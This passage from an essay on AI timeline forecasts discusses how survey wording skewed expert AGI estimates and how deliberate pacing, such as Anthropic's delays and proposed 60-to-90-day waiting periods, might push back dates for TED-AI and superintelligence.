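*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that the answers also differed greatly depending on how the question was asked. The organisers gave some researchers a year and asked for a probability, and gave others a probability and asked for a year, although both questions were about the same distribution. Most respondents probably had no forecast beforehand and produced one on the spot, so the survey is better evidence that experts had no settled view than that they expected to wait until 2047.

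Forecasters who define their terms, as Cotra and Greenblatt do, should be less prone to the survey's problem. But a reader who treated "AGI", "TED-AI" and "general AI" as synonyms would repeat it, and could mistake a difference in wording for a disagreement about technology.

### Fastest feasible progress and likely progress

For its latest dates, which are among the earliest in the table, the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody slows AI down on purpose. A forecast of what will actually happen also has to account for how likely a deliberate delay is and how long it would last.

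In November 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect on capabilities is small because Anthropic's research continues, so the model it trains in January should benefit from six more weeks of discoveries.

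A shorter wait can have a larger effect if it applies to every new model. Anthropic has also said that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Lifland estimates that continuing this would delay SAR by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four weeks. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. If that began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, Lifland thinks it would delay SAR by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five months, which would also widen the gap between them.

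*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Researchers would lose little, because they could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. These results agree with Lifland's, but they come from the AI Futures Project's own model, so they are not independent evidence.

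Governments could impose much longer delays. A panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, gives a 19% chance that deliberate slowdowns of any kind will delay TED-AI by a year or more. In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar added the panel's estimates to the AI Futures Project's November forecasts, which made the median date seven to nine months later. That shift is roughly twice the panel's median delay of about four months, because a few possible delays are very long. The same effect makes subtracting medians misleading.

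Oscar's calculation assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whether AI progress is fast or slow. He doubts this, since governments have more time to pass laws if progress is slow. The panelists who thought government-mandated delays least likely tended to expect the earliest AI. If fast progress leaves governments too little time to act, the median would probably move by less than seven to nine months, and the late dates would move by more.

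Conditions like these explain little of the disagreement in the main table. Adding nine months to a TED-AI date of early 2028 still leaves it about six years before Greenblatt's median and sixteen before Erdil's. A slowdown could have a larger effect on the gap between remote work and industry. If governments restricted AI research but let companies keep building robots and power plants, TED-AI would come later while industrial capacity kept growing, so factories might need much less time to catch up once TED-AI arrived.
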